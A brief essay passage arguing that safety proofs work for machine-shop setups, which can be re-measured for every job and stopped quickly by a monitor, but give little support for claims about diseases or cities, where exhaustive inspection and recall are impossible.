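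Dickson's point about inspection still holds. The proof for one machine doesn't apply to an identical machine until someone has measured that setup too, and it no longer applies to the first machine once someone moves a clamp. Shops can manage this because they have few things to measure and can measure them again for every job.

That gives little support to proofs about a disease or a whole city, where nobody can list everything that would have to be measured. A milling machine can also reach a safe state quickly. If a monitor detects that the part has slipped, the axes can stop within a few centimetres. Nobody can recall a disease once it has begun to spread.
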